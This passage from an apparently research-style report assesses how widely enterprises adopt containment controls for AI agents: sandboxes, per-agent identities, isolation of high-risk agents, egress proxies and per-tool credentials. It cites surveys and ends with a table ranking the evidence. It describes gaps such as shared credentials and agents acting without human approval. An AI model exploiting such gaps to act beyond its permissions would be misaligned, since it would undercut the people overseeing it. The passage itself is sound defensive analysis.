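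A company can also give each agent its own identity without giving each tool its own credential. If the document assistant had been the only agent using its original service account, the company could have truthfully reported that the agent had its own identity, even though `run_python` could still have read the database password.

VentureBeat, a technology news site, asked more directly about isolation. Its survey covered 107 enterprises, according to AInauten's *The agent security gap*. Of these, 30% isolated their high-risk agents in a sandbox, 32% gave every agent its own identity with limited rights, and 69% had agents that shared credentials (*69% of enterprises deploy AI agents with shared credentials*, 2026).

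According to *The agent security gap*, a repost of the article on startup-kit-arabic.lovable.app, 35% of firms with 101 to 1,000 employees isolated high-risk agents, compared with 20% of larger firms. The overall figure of 30% implies roughly 70 mid-sized firms and 37 large ones. The 20% would then be seven or eight companies, and a 15-point gap between groups this small could easily be due to chance.

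VentureBeat's *Agentic security* appears to report a later round. About two-thirds of enterprises enforced limited permissions while agents were running, but fewer than one in five isolated their high-risk agents. According to a summary on thenote.app, 49% gave each agent its own identity. Compared with the July figures, isolation seems less common and separate identities more common. Changes of this size could come from different respondents or slightly different questions, so they are weak evidence of a trend. Isolation was a minority practice in both rounds.

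The same summary reports that 92% of enterprises rely mainly on security features from their cloud or AI provider. If so, those providers' defaults largely determine which controls companies have, and companies will often leave a sandbox that permits every public host by default unchanged.

Respondents may also overestimate their own protection. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* cites a survey of 919 executives and practitioners by the software company Gravitee. In it, 82% of executives said their policies protected them from unauthorised agent actions, but only 21% could see what their agents were doing at runtime. Companies seem somewhat better at keeping records. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 49% of organisations can audit every action their agents take, while 70% let agents act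 without human approval.

### Applications built with LangChain or LlamaIndex

None of these studies measures how many LangChain or LlamaIndex applications use an egress proxy, restricted mounts or separate credentials for each tool. The eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined all have hand-written loops, and none uses LangChain at runtime. Staufer and colleagues excluded development frameworks because they wanted products that work without programming. The organisational surveys cover AI agents in general, so they may include LangChain or LlamaIndex applications but don't report them separately.

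Using the figures for coding agents to fill this gap would be risky. A coding agent's vendor decides whether to include a sandbox, and millions of users get the same one. LangChain is a library that runs inside the application's own process, so developers who use it have to supply the outer boundary. Adoption could be lower than for coding agents because each team has to do this work itself. It could also be higher, since server applications often run in containers already and many companies restrict their servers' outgoing traffic for other reasons.

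LangChain's security policy recommends read-only permissions and sandboxes but leaves deployers to implement them. The policy doesn't show whether developers follow this advice.

Researchers could answer part of the question with UpGuard's method, by searching public repositories that use LangChain or LlamaIndex and counting how many include Kubernetes network policies, read-only mounts or containers that run without administrator rights. The count would overrepresent demonstration projects and miss firewall rules that companies keep in their cloud accounts, but it would still show whether developers copy these controls along with the sample code.

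So far, the evidence for server-side controls comes from individual examples, such as Stripe's and Zulip's use of Smokescreen and the production system simedw describes. These cases show that the designs work in practice, but companies that write about their security are unlikely to be typical.

### How well the evidence supports each measure

The table runs from the best-evidenced measure to the least.

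| Measure | Best evidence of adoption | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes in coding agents | Source code of eleven agents | How many users turn them on or off |
| Restricted network by default | Documentation for Codex and Copilot | How many users widen the access |
| A separate identity for each agent | Surveys, with results from 32% to 54.5% | Whether each tool has its own credential |
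| Isolation of high-risk agents | VentureBeat's surveys, at 30% or less | What respondents count as isolation |
| Limits that users set in advance | About half of 107 practitioners | How many of the limits are enforced |
| Egress proxies on servers | Examples such as Stripe and Zulip | How many other companies have one |
| Restricted mounts and per-tool credentials on servers | Products and guides that offer them | How many companies use them |

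Sandboxes rank first because anyone with the source code can check them. Separate identities rank above isolation because several organisations have asked about them, although the answers vary widely. UpGuard's count of deny rules is precise, but it covers only one settings file for one product, so it doesn't raise the rank of user-set limits.

A low position means there is little evidence of adoption, but the measure may still be common. Companies filtered their servers' outgoing traffic long before language models existed, and they have good reason not to publish their firewall rules. Per-tool credentials are more likely to be rare as well as poorly documented, since many organisations report that whole agents still share an account.
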